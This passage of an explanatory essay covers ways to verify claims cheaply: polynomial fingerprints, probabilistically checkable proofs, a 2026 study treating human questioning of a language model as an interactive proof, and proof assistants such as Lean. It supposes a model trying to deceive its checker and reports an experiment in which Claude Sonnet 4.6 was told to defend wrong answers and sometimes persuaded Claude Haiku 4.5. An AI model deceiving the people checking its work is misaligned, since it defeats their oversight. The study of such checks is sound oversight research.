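A guarantee can also sound stronger than it is. If 20 percent of a system's briefings contain fabrications, the system meets an 80 percent guarantee without deleting anything.

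### Formats in which a few checks are enough

In ordinary prose, one true claim is weak evidence that the claims around it are true. Some mathematical formats, however, spread any error so widely that a few random checks are likely to find it.

Suppose two archives want to know whether their copies of a list of 100 whole numbers, each below 10,007, are identical. If the copies differ in one place, comparing ten random entries finds the difference only 10 percent of the time. Instead, the archives can use the numbers as coefficients in a formula:

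a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉₉x⁹⁹

Each archive puts the same random x, from 0 to 10,006, into its own formula and divides the result by the prime number 10,007. The archives then compare remainders. Two different formulas of this kind can give the same remainder for at most 99 of the 10,007 possible values of x, so one comparison reveals the difference at least 99 percent of the time.

Probabilistically checkable proofs apply this idea to mathematical proofs. In the early 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and other computer scientists showed that a formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. If no valid proof exists, any attempt to write one in this form will fail the test at least half the time, so the chance of passing ten separate tests is less than one in 1,000.

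In prose, correcting claim 47 would leave the briefing's other 99 claims unchanged, so checking those claims can't expose the error. Encoding the briefing as numbers wouldn't help either, because the archives' test would show only whether two copies match, not whether Dodge wrote the book.

### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows when a person can rely on a few checks of a model's claim, even if the model is trying to deceive them. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. In the paper's version, the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

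Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes one correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the product of these probabilities down to a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. The chance of accepting a false claim is then no higher than that limit, whatever the model outputs. But each added check also gives a true claim another chance to fail through human error, so a review can include too many checks.

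Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a person can use a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. The researchers assumed that someone doing the full multiplication would make a mistake about 6 percent of the time, and so might accept a wrong answer that often. Under their assumptions, five quick tests, which together take as much effort as the full multiplication, would accept a wrong product at most 3.3 percent of the time. They would accept a right one at least 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the full multiplication.

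The method does much worse on a list. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 percent chance of picking the broken one. If the person performs each check correctly 90 percent of the time, meeting the 5 percent limit takes more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the problem about 1 percent of the time, if the person's mistakes are independent. Random checks suit the matrix product because any error there has a good chance of affecting each test, but the briefing is more like the schedule.

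Nobody has measured c for human reviewers. The proof requires a minimum that holds for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers presented confusingly, so an average success rate isn't enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AI models in both roles, but let the verifier question freely instead of following prescribed checks. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 hard science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6 percent of them, or 9 percent when they also told Sonnet to be strategic. Questioning didn't help on a harder exam, where Haiku couldn't judge the replies. Although Sonnet was answering honestly, Haiku accepted 32 percent of its wrong first answers unchanged and only 25 percent of its right ones.

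### Proof assistants

Mathematicians can avoid sampling by using a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core program does the final checking, so the reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether a person or an AI model.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The person checking the statement should also check that the proof has no unproved assumptions or placeholders for missing steps.

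A proof assistant checks the proof, which can run to thousands of lines, and leaves the reviewer to read the statement and its definitions, which usually takes far less work. This makes proof assistants one of the most efficient ways to use a reviewer's time, but only for claims that follow from definitions and axioms. They could check a calculation in the briefing, but not whether Harold Dodge wrote *The Economics of the Small Lot*.
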